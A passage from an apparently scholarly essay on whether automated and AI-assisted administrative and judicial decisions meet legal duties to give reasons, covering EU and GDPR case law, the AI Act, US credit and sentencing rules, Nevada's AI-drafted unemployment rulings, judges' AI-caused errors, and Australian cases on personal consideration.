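European Union law comes fairly close to requiring the long letter, at least from some authorities. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires reasons for legal acts, and Article 41 of the Charter makes them part of an individual right. According to *Article 41* (Fink and Gentile, 2023), the reasons must be clear enough for a court to review the decision and for the person to judge whether it is sound. An authority must also hear the person before deciding against them, and its reasons must reflect what they told it. So if the claimant sent in the employer's letter, a statement that ignores it is defective, however well it explains the score. But the EU courts do not expect an authority to discuss every relevant fact, and the detail they require depends on the circumstances.

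Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies. A similar general principle binds national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law, so an office that pays a purely national benefit may be subject only to national rules, which can be weaker. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires authorities to state their main factual and legal grounds, but they may omit these from decisions issued in bulk or with automatic equipment if the circumstances do not call for them.

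Fink and Gentile give the example of a border officer who refuses someone entry because an AI system labelled them a security risk. If the officer cannot find out what led to the label, the officer can only explain the refusal with "because the AI system said so", which falls short of the Article 41 standard. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice similarly warned that when nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy.

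*Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022) examines whether EU bodies can meet the duty to give reasons when AI informs their decisions. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves some points unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, are more hopeful. They think automated systems can satisfy the rule of law if authorities give detailed reasons, especially about the information and data they used, because human review can't work without them. Both articles predate the EU's most important ruling on explanations and the final AI Act. Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, still describes the legal framework as fragmented.

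### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Yet the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

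An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had explained too little. The agency added nothing, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert proposed giving her her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year.

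The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since most people could not understand them. The explanation must let the person see which of their data the software used, and a company is not excused from giving it because the system is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits claimant, for example, might be told, "With regular earnings, your claim would have scored 4."

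The word "actually" meant that if the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the agency had to explain the difference. The court also limited the defence of trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

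The ruling covers the output and the data behind it very well, but not why a poor score justified refusing someone a €10 contract, which only the operator could have explained. It also applies only to solely automated decisions. After the SCHUFA judgment, these include scores that someone else relies on heavily, so a claimant whose caseworker accepts the 7 without question has a good argument for an explanation of it. The argument is weaker if the caseworker really weighed the file, even if the score made the difference.

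### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's Article 86 is meant for that second claimant. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" from a listed high-risk system, whether or not a person was involved. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

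Under a broad reading of Article 86, the main elements of the decision include the employer's letter and the caseworker's reason for doubting it, but under a narrow reading the office need only list the score, the threshold and the suspension. The office has to explain the decision only if the claimant asks. The article also excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, allows exceptions under EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

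The starting date of the Article 86 right is unclear. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most of the high-risk rules, did not change Article 86. The right is therefore formally in force, but the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, which now applies from 2 December 2027 for benefits, credit and employment.

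A claimant's lawyer could reply that the Act lists these uses in an annex, so anybody can recognise a listed system without the classification rule. A bigger obstacle is the amended exemption for older systems. For high-risk systems in service before the postponed date, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Every system in use today counts as an older system. Read literally, the exemption could leave a claimant whose office bought its fraud score this year unable to use their right until 2030.

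### Credit refusals and a sentencing form

American law requires much less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, an applicant refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. These must describe the "factors actually considered or scored", as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stressed in *Circular 2023-03* (2023). Lenders usually pick them from a set of standard codes. The regulation's sample form lists 23 ready-made reasons and one open-ended one, according to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials* (2023).

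The official commentary on Regulation B requires little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and need not explain why a factor such as the age of a car predicts repayment. If a score is inconclusive and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's own assessment.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons behind a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of employment and 12 for existing debts:

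| Comparison group | Average for employment | Applicant's shortfall | Average for debts | Applicant's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who barely passed | 30 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| All applicants | 32 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

One method ranks employment first and the other ranks debts first, though the software and the applicant are the same. Each ranking is accurate about something, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix first would get different advice depending on the method.

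In the 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to tick the closest box when it does not accurately reflect their reason. If a lender cuts somebody's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is too vague, as Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) reports. The lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

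On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), its earlier guidance on complex algorithms, and its website now marks the 2023 circular as archived. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the statute or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less idea of how strictly the CFPB would read the requirement.

There is a decent case for such short notices. The CFPB (2024) describes them as a way to detect discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes. A code works reasonably well for correcting mistakes, such as a wrong job start date in the lender's records, and lenders can produce codes for millions of applicants at almost no cost.

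The reasons at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018) were even thinner. No software was involved, but the federal sentencing guidelines work much like an algorithm, because they turn an offence and a criminal record into a recommended range of months. Adaucto Chavez-Meza had received 135 months for a drug offence, the bottom of a range of 135 to 168. When the range was later lowered to 108 to 135, he asked for 108. The judge gave him 114, on a form certifying that the judge had taken the guidelines' policy and the statutory sentencing factors into account, but the form did not explain the extra six months.

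The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to three. It assumed that the judge owed some explanation and found the form adequate in light of the whole record. The same judge had passed the original sentence and evidently thought 135 months was high enough, so a new sentence slightly above the minimum was no surprise. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the form gave an appeal court too little to review. Jackson & Campbell's *Court Upholds District Court Judge's Explanation For A Sentencing Modification* reports that he wanted only to add a few more categories to the form, for the factors that most often matter.

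The majority left open the possibility that other cases would need a fuller explanation, and its reasoning would not help the benefits office much. The judge in Chavez-Meza could rely on an earlier hearing about the same man. A caseworker suspending a payment for the first time has no such record to support a form certifying that they "considered the file".

The rules reach quite different layers:

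| Rule | Output | Data behind it | Relevance to the legal question | Other evidence | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to give reasons | If the decision rests on it | Unclear | If the decision rests on the output | Main points, including what the person submitted | As far as needed to follow the reasoning |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Its role | Not expressly | Arguably, through its role | If a "main element" | Not expressly |
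| Regulation B | No | Principal factors | No | If it was a principal reason | No |
| The form in *Chavez-Meza* | General reference to the guidelines | No | No | General statement that the judge considered it | No |

*Loomis* requires a judge to name other factors that independently support the sentence, but not to explain how those factors compare with the score. Colorado's notice describes the decision and the system's role in it. None of these rules expressly requires all six layers. They are weakest on conflicts, the layer most likely to show whether the caseworker took the employer's letter seriously.

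### Why an explanation of the score is not a reason to act on it

Olsen and colleagues' distinction between causal and legal explanation applies here too. Even a flawless account of the software, including every input and weight, does not explain why the caseworker thought a score of 7 justified stopping the payments.

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) makes a similar complaint about research on explainable AI. It argues that most explanations describe how a system works, and that the people affected should also get justifications. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* says an organisation should explain the reasoning behind the output and, separately, if a person was meaningfully involved, how and why that person reached their judgement with its help.

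A caseworker can also have an excellent reason to suspend without knowing how the software arrived at 7. If the bank statements show a second salary that the claimant never declared, the office can justify the suspension from the statements alone. Sarid and Ben-Zvi object in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that relying on inscrutable predictions undermines the respect for people's agency that adequate reasons express. This seems right about the border officer who has only a label, but it is less convincing about the second salary, because there the prediction only led somebody to look.

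Still, it matters whose claims the office reviews. Through much of the 2010s, Dutch tax officials used a self-learning algorithm to identify childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The legal scholar Cofone recounts in a 2026 essay that dual nationality was among the characteristics that raised a family's risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the civil servants who reviewed flagged claims received no information about why the system had flagged them. Such an official could write a careful, accurate letter about missing receipts, and the parent would never learn that nationality had contributed to the flag. A claimant therefore needs both an explanation of why the software selected their claim and the official's reasons for ruling against them.

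### What a technical explanation can prove

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that technical explanations help much in challenging decisions. Anyone can trace how a simple model, such as a short decision tree, gets from the data to the result. Explaining a complex model requires "post-hoc" methods, which approximate its behaviour from outside. Douglas argues that nobody can guarantee these approximations are accurate, so they are not a reliable basis for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. The argument rests on how the methods work, not on experiments, but a small example shows that the problem is real.

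One popular method, Shapley values, divides a score among the facts that produced it. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose the software gives a claim 9 points if it has both irregular earnings and a large deposit, and 5 points otherwise. Each fact adds nothing when it comes first and 4 points when it comes second, so each gets a Shapley value of 2.

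A claimant who scored 9 and can prove that the deposit was a bank error might subtract 2, get 7, and conclude that the office would recommend suspension anyway. But without the deposit the score would be 5, well below the threshold. The claimant would then drop a winning argument because of an explanation that is mathematically correct.

Douglas's criticism has less force against the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. The office can remove the deposit and run the software again to find out what the score would have been without it. If the software always gives the same score for the same data, the answer is exact, however complex the model. But the office chooses which change to report. It could instead write "With regular earnings, you would have scored 5", which is equally true but useless to somebody whose trade pays irregularly.

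A good technical explanation can therefore expose some mistakes. The claimant may see that the software used the wrong amount, took account of nationality, or never received the employer's letter. A list of the data would be enough to reveal the wrong amount or the missing letter, and the GDPR gives people a separate right of access to that data.

Douglas would restrict full automation to models simple enough to interpret, and would not automate predictions of human behaviour at all where people's own choices affect the outcome. He accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the difference in accuracy is often small or absent for structured records, which make up most of a benefits office's data. The restriction might therefore reduce accuracy less than Douglas supposes.

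Even a perfectly transparent model cannot show that its score is wrong about a particular person. If 100 claimants score 7 because of irregular earnings and a large deposit, and 60 of them are committing fraud, the 40 honest claimants will receive the same accurate explanation of their score as the other 60. To tell an honest claimant from a fraudulent one, the caseworker needs information the software did not have, such as the payslip.

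## Reasons drafted by language models

To write the long letter to the benefits claimant, somebody had to compare the bank statements with the declared earnings and read the employer's letter closely. The claimant could therefore reasonably infer that a person had looked at the case. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write much the same letter from a scanned file in seconds, and the caseworker can sign it without opening the file.

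A hypothetical example shows how this affects the letter's value as evidence that someone read the file. Suppose half of all caseworkers read the file before deciding. Nine in ten of those who read it write a specific letter, and one in ten of those who don't read it write one anyway. A claimant who gets a specific letter can then be 90 per cent confident that somebody read the file. If a language model enables nine in ten of the non-readers to send a specific letter too, that confidence falls to 50 per cent, the same as before the letter arrived, even if the letter is accurate.

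Models also weaken the check that Schauer saw in the judgment that "will not write", because a model can usually produce reasons for suspending the payment and equally good reasons for not suspending it. A conscientious caseworker could ask for both drafts and compare them, which might well improve the decision, but a duty to give reasons doesn't require this.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When Nevada refuses someone unemployment benefit, they can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears the evidence and writes a ruling. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for a system that drafts these rulings. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describe the process:

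1. The referee holds the hearing by video, and software transcribes it.
2. The model takes in the transcript and the documents, and retrieves relevant law and earlier appeals from a database.
3. It drafts a decision that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. A referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it.
5. A referee who disagrees revises the draft, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

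The investigation is a sensible way to find faults in the model. But it happens only when a referee disagrees, so it could discourage disagreement in the same way as a departure rule, even if nobody intends it to.

The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, promised that the model would save a lot of time. The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that a ruling took a referee three hours on average and that the model could issue one in five minutes. In 2025 the agency's head of IT, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the referee "another three to five" to check for errors.

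Stanfield also said that a hearing can last up to five hours. At ordinary speaking and reading speeds, a transcript of that length would run to about 45,000 words and take three hours to read. In five minutes, a referee can read the draft and perhaps look up a citation or two. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings only happen "if the review is very cursory".

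Stanfield answers that the referees took part in the hearing and know what they are looking for. This is a good answer, and it makes Nevada a better case than an office where the caseworker sees only a file. A referee who remembers a witness contradicting herself will notice if the draft calls her consistent. Memory is less help in checking details in the exhibits, or when the referee has heard thirty other appeals in the three weeks since the hearing.

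The agency has since given a more realistic estimate of the review time. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that checking a draft would add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Since a simple appeal could take as little as 10 minutes without the model, the new process may be slower for the easiest cases. It would still cut the time for a three-hour ruling by more than 80 per cent.

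Sources disagree about when the system started work. Route Fifty wrote in May 2025 as if it were already running and reported that approvals had become four times faster. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, reported a cut in turnaround time of up to 75 per cent. Yet in March 2026 the agency was still testing the model on old appeals and planned to introduce it "in the coming weeks", so the earlier figures probably came from tests. *Wrong answers, faster*, an undated opinion piece by the consultant Bryan Driscoll in The Nevada Independent, treats the rollout as complete.

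The model can't have done much to clear the backlog either. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024, before the planned launch, that the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 cases to fewer than 5,000.

Problems with accuracy caused the delay. In tests the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, though Sewell says the agency has fixed both problems. The contract requires that nine in ten of the model's decisions be correct, as judged by state workers. If the model only just met this target, referees would have to catch 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000 appeals. The target also covers only the decision, and a draft can reach the right result while attributing to the claimant something they never said.

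An invented fact could be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. The court defers because the referee heard the witnesses. If the referee signed the model's finding without checking it, the court would be deferring to a judgment the referee never made.

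Driscoll predicts that the review will become a formality, because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will seem to be holding up a process designed for speed. That is plausible, but Driscoll has no data from Nevada, and the agency's award entry does not give how often referees changed a draft, which would help test the prediction.

### Two federal court orders

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who do not appear in the record. Three weeks earlier Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. It contained made-up quotations from other judgments and reported that courts had refused to dismiss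 suits that they had in fact dismissed.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* recounts that the parties' lawyers found the errors. Mississippi's attorney general asked Wingate to correct the order. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" and replaced the order with a new version that carried the original date. A lawyer for CorMedix wrote to Neals, who withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, shareholders in another case had cited it as persuasive precedent, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025).

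Neither judge publicly explained what had happened until Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them that October. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Both judges said that staff had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

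This may be what happened. But a human clerk's early draft tends to look unfinished, with gaps where the citations should go, while the AI-assisted drafts evidently looked complete enough to be mistaken for final versions.

The two judges chose different remedies. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach printouts of every case a draft cites. This restores some of the effort that the software had removed. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought a ban was the wrong response.

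In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley noted that the errors in both cases were caught by sophisticated parties with the resources to push back. He feared that the truth might never have come out if the litigant had been poor or had no lawyer. Most people appealing a benefit decision are closer to that position.

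Invented quotations are also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up the judgment and find that the sentence isn't there. If the draft had quoted every case correctly but ignored the defendant's best argument, the lawyers could have complained about the reasoning, but nobody would have suspected that the judge had not checked the draft. Hallucinations, as engineers call a model's inventions, have so far been an accidental sign that a draft went unread. As models invent less, unread drafts will be harder to spot because the reasons in them will be more accurate.

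### Must a person do the reasoning?

Pasquale thinks that in most cases a human must work out the reasons in response to the parties' arguments, and that it is not enough for the reasons to be good. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as ticketing a driver whom a camera filmed running a red light or issuing a fishing licence online.

Pasquale expects the reply that the model is just a new kind of law clerk, since clerks have drafted judgments for generations and few people think this makes the judgments void. He answers that clerks apply the law to a world they have some experience of, while a model only predicts the next word. He thinks a legal opinion should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, including some grasp of what defeat would mean for the losing party.

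A draft can apply the law correctly even though a model produced it by predicting text, so the point about prediction is weaker than it looks. In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used AI tools generally produced better legal work, and worked faster, than those without them, although one of the two tools also increased hallucinations. Newer models are considerably stronger.

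A better reason to distinguish clerks from models is that a clerk who drafts a judgment has gone through the file and can tell the judge that a witness seemed evasive or that the conclusion felt wrong. Even if the judge barely reads the draft, at least one person has considered the case, whereas with a model's draft possibly nobody has. The clerk system was always a compromise with the ideal that judges think for themselves, and it worked partly because the clerk did the thinking that the judge did not.

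Pasquale also argues that the comparison with clerks may be irrelevant, because in some legal systems the decision-maker must personally engage with what the parties submitted. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, judges held that a minister could not rely on a summary of the submissions, whoever wrote it. This argument applies regardless of what models can do, but it has less force in the United States, where courts mainly require an adequate explanation.

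Another reply is that official reasons were never very thoughtful. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, points out that a refused applicant usually gets boilerplate stating the rules, a line saying their information did not meet the criteria, and instructions for appealing. The law does not require an explanation of how the official's brain reached the result, so Slosser would hold software to the same standard as people.

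That is a fair point about quality, but a model's letter can mislead the claimant about how much attention the case received. It includes the back pay and the €1,800, and readers have learned to treat such details as signs of care. A template doesn't mislead in this way, because the claimant can see that it would fit many other people.

Slosser's own proposal partly meets this objection. For each case, an official and a machine would both write a draft, and a senior civil servant would choose the more convincing one without knowing which was which. This would ensure that somebody had always read the file. But the office would save little labour, and the more convincing draft may not be the more accurate one. Slosser limits the idea to routine written decisions and admits that it could entrench today's low standard of explanation.

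The most practical reply is that officials also make mistakes when they write reasons themselves. A tired caseworker on the fortieth file of the day may forget an employer's letter or cite a repealed rule. A model can cover every document, and a good draft may leave the caseworker time to think about the hard part of the case. For a claimant deciding whether to appeal, an accurate and complete statement is more useful than a sincere but confused one. Pasquale himself cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a reasonable way to get decent decisions without using too many resources.

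This reply succeeds if the purpose of reasons is to help people challenge decisions. It is much weaker if the purpose is to discipline the writer's thinking, or to give the claimant the attention that the office owes them. It also assumes that somebody checks the draft properly. Checking each sentence against its source catches false statements, but catching an omission requires knowing what else is in the file. In a Home Office pilot with results published in 2025, 9 per cent of AI summaries of asylum interviews were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An official who had only the summaries would have had trouble telling which ones left something out.

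### What a draft does to the person who edits it

Even a careful editor may be influenced by the draft. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and then write one analytical and one creative piece about it. Those who got help saw a complete AI answer for the analysis, and key points and a suggested structure for the creative piece. The researchers scored every response, including those written without help, for similarity to the same AI text.

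People who saw the complete answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. The task may explain the difference, because the experiment always paired complete answers with the analytical task and outlines with the creative one. The result therefore suggests, but can't establish, that an office could reduce a model's influence by asking it for an outline of the issues instead of a finished ruling.

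Similarity is also an ambiguous measure of deliberation. The researchers made sure that the AI texts contained no errors, so borrowing from them was often reasonable. A referee who changes nothing in a correct draft may have checked every line. If an agency used similarity scores to detect rubber-stamping, its staff would learn to make superficial wording changes to avoid being flagged.

Experiments on opinions are more troubling. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that suggested text. For some participants, the researchers set the assistant to favour one side, and both what these people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards shifted towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the assistant's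 bias. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

If the same happens to referees, one who starts from a draft denying the claim may end up sincerely believing the denial. Asking whether they agree with the ruling would then reveal nothing. But none of these participants was an official with a real case, and people may hold a view about social media more loosely than a view about a witness they questioned for an hour. The results are still a good reason to decide before reading the draft. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews with judges who adopted AI early, some of whom had experimented with using it to draft opinions, but only after deciding the case independently.

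### What judges must check and disclose

Judges in many places now have guidance on drafting with AI, though most of it is advisory. The judiciary of England and Wales issued its latest guidance in October 2025. The US federal courts have had interim guidance since July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised in a letter to Grassley. UNESCO published guidelines for courts worldwide in December 2025, based on 15 principles.

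| Guidance | What to check | What to disclose | What stays with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | The accuracy of any information from an AI tool, before relying on it | No general duty to describe research or preparatory work | Personal responsibility for everything in the judge's name; AI not recommended for legal analysis |
| US federal courts (interim) | All AI-generated content, independently | Users should consider whether to disclose, and to whom | Deciding cases; extreme caution with novel legal questions |
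| UNESCO | Accuracy and reliability | Courts should be open about their use of AI | The decision, which AI may assist but not replace |

All three sets of guidance keep the decision with the judge, but they would be hard to enforce against a judge who decides by approving a draft. Their advice on checking drafts is more useful, and if Wingate's and Neals's staff had followed it, they would have caught the invented quotations. Checking works less well for finding what a draft leaves out.

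*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), an earlier set of American guidelines, warns that judges who get information or analysis from AI may rely on material that the parties never had a chance to rebut. A clerk's research has always carried some of this risk, but a model can introduce, unnoticed, an argument that neither side made. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lists drafting routine administrative orders and summarising exhibits and briefs among its suggested uses. Summarising may separate a judge from the evidence more than help with a routine order would, even though it looks like the more modest task.

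Practice in the US federal courts varies widely. Each of the 94 districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that about a third allow AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter have no official policy. Some 61 per cent had not been offered training or didn't know whether they had.

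The guidelines differ most on disclosure, which matters because readers can no longer tell from the text of a decision how it was written. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute over documents in a British tax tribunal, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed, without being required to, that he had used AI to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries, and had not used it for legal research. In Nevada, the agency does not need claimants' consent to have a model draft their rulings, and claimants may never learn that one did.

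Some judges require more of lawyers than the guidance requires of judges. Grassley praised Judge Cronan of New York for requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI and to certify that they "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy". A referee or judge could similarly certify that they had read the evidence and reached a view before opening the draft. People can also sign such a statement without thinking, but unlike a well-written ruling, it makes a claim that an auditor could check against the system's record of which documents the signer opened and when.

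## How courts test whether the decision-maker considered the case

A claimant who suspects that nobody read the employer's letter may have to prove it in court. Judges can't observe a caseworker's thinking, so they rely on indirect evidence. Australian judges ask whether the official engaged with the material, and they look at emails, page counts and the time the official took. American and Canadian judges mostly look only at the reasons and the file. English judges can also ask whether the authority found out enough before it decided, which could matter a good deal when the authority used software.

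### A minister and some sealed envelopes

The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). Developers wanted to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, which its Aboriginal owners call Kumarangk. A group of Ngarrindjeri women objected that the site was sacred, for reasons they could not reveal to men. Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the bridge. The statute required him to consider the written representations before doing so, but some were in envelopes marked for women only. He did not open these and relied on a woman on his staff who had read them.

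The court held that the ban was unlawful. Bedford and Billings, in *Tickner v Chapman (1995) 57 FCR 451*, give two grounds: the public notice had described the area too vaguely, and the minister had not given the women's representations enough personal consideration. He had a respectful reason for not reading them, but it did not make the decision lawful.

The three judges described the duty to consider slightly differently. Chief Justice Black said it involved "an active intellectual process" directed at the document. Justice Burchett said that assistants could help a minister identify the facts and arguments, but that the minister could not simply adopt their view of what the arguments were worth. Justice Kiefel went further and held that "a mere summary" was not enough, because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of the representations.

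Under Burchett's test, a colleague may tell the benefits caseworker that the employer's letter explains the deposit as back pay, but the caseworker must decide whether to believe it. A fraud score of 7 does not help the caseworker learn the facts, such as what the letter contains. It is purely an assessment, and Burchett said the minister had to make the assessment himself.

### Forty-three minutes

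On 14 December 2016, the Federal Court of Australia quashed the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men with past links to motorcycle gangs, and ordered their immediate release. About four hours later, while both were still in detention, the minister cancelled the visas again. The men challenged the new cancellations in the Federal Court in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017).

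The judges reconstructed the evening from emails and text messages. Officials sent the papers to the minister's office at 7:37 and 7:43 pm, about 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao and 330 on Mr Taulahi. The minister signed the Taulahi decision at 8:18 and the Carrascalao decision at 8:25. With five minutes allowed for printing, he had at most 43 minutes for both. If he finished one file before turning to the other, he had at most 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao.

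The court held that 43 minutes was too little time for an active intellectual process and set both decisions aside. Reading speed can't fully explain this, because a quick reader could finish the department's two submissions and two draft statements of reasons, only 41 pages in total, in that time. But the submissions also directed the minister to the attachments, the decisions would seriously affect two families, and the men had no right to be heard beforehand. The minister had dealt with both cases before, but seven or eight months earlier and partly on different information.

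The minister had signed the department's draft reasons unchanged. The draft stated repeatedly that he had "considered" or "noted" various matters, and that he had given "full consideration" to all the information. The judges accepted that he may have believed this, but they took each of those words to describe a state of mind he had to form, and concluded that he had not had time to form so many. They were more confident in this conclusion because neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence.

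Donnelly (2018) thinks the court was right about the decisions as a whole, but finds it paradoxical that the court also tried hard to show that the minister had engaged actively with parts of them. For example, the judges relied on a sentence in the same signed reasons to find that he had considered whether to act without notice. If the minister had no time for the thoughts that the reasons describe, it's hard to see why the judges should have trusted that sentence more than the others.

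The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) suggests how far courts may go in inferring from the time a decision took that the decision-maker did not consider the case. Staff put about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 am. At 10:14 his office learned that a court had quashed his earlier decision, and at 10:25 he signed a new one. The first judge, who had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment, thought the minister might have started reading at 9:16, which would have given him 69 minutes. On appeal, the majority concluded that he had taken only 11 minutes, and quashed the new decision.

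In the Federal Court of Australia's *Po’oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), the minister had a 414-page brief and wrote on the decision that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on it. The judge rejected the challenge and refused to work out how long the brief should have taken to read, calling this a "dangerous pathway" towards reviewing the merits, or deciding the case afresh.

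| Case | Papers | Time | Pages per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao* | About 700 pages in two files | At most 43 minutes | 16 | Set aside |
| *Chetcuti* | About 130 pages | 11 minutes | 12 | Set aside |
| *Po'oi* | 414 pages | 100 minutes | 4 | Upheld |

If the benefits caseworker signs 40 suspensions in an hour and each file has 12 pages, each claimant gets 90 seconds. That is eight pages a minute, a pace between those in *Chetcuti* and *Po'oi*. A claimant could argue that losing the money they live on is serious and that nobody heard their side first. The office could reply that the caseworker already knew some of the files or concentrated on the pages that mattered. The claimant would have to prove that the caseworker failed to consider the case, and the Federal Court of Australia requires "clear evidence" of that. Ninety seconds might not be clear enough evidence,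 though a two-second approval probably would be.

Mr Carrascalao also argued that the minister had paid only lip service to the letters from him, his brother-in-law and his solicitor. The court rejected that argument because the inference it had drawn about 370 pages did not extend to a few pages that the department had also summarised. An argument based on the time taken is strongest when someone signed off a large file quickly. It does little to show whether a caseworker with 90 seconds read a one-page letter.

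### When a summary is enough

In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia reduced the duty further. Joseph McQueen, an American, asked the minister to restore his visa. The department supplied a 13-page submission, a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing, and 213 pages of representations and other material. The minister read only the submission and the draft. The proof that he had made a decision was a photograph of the signed page, in a ring binder open on somebody's lap in a car.

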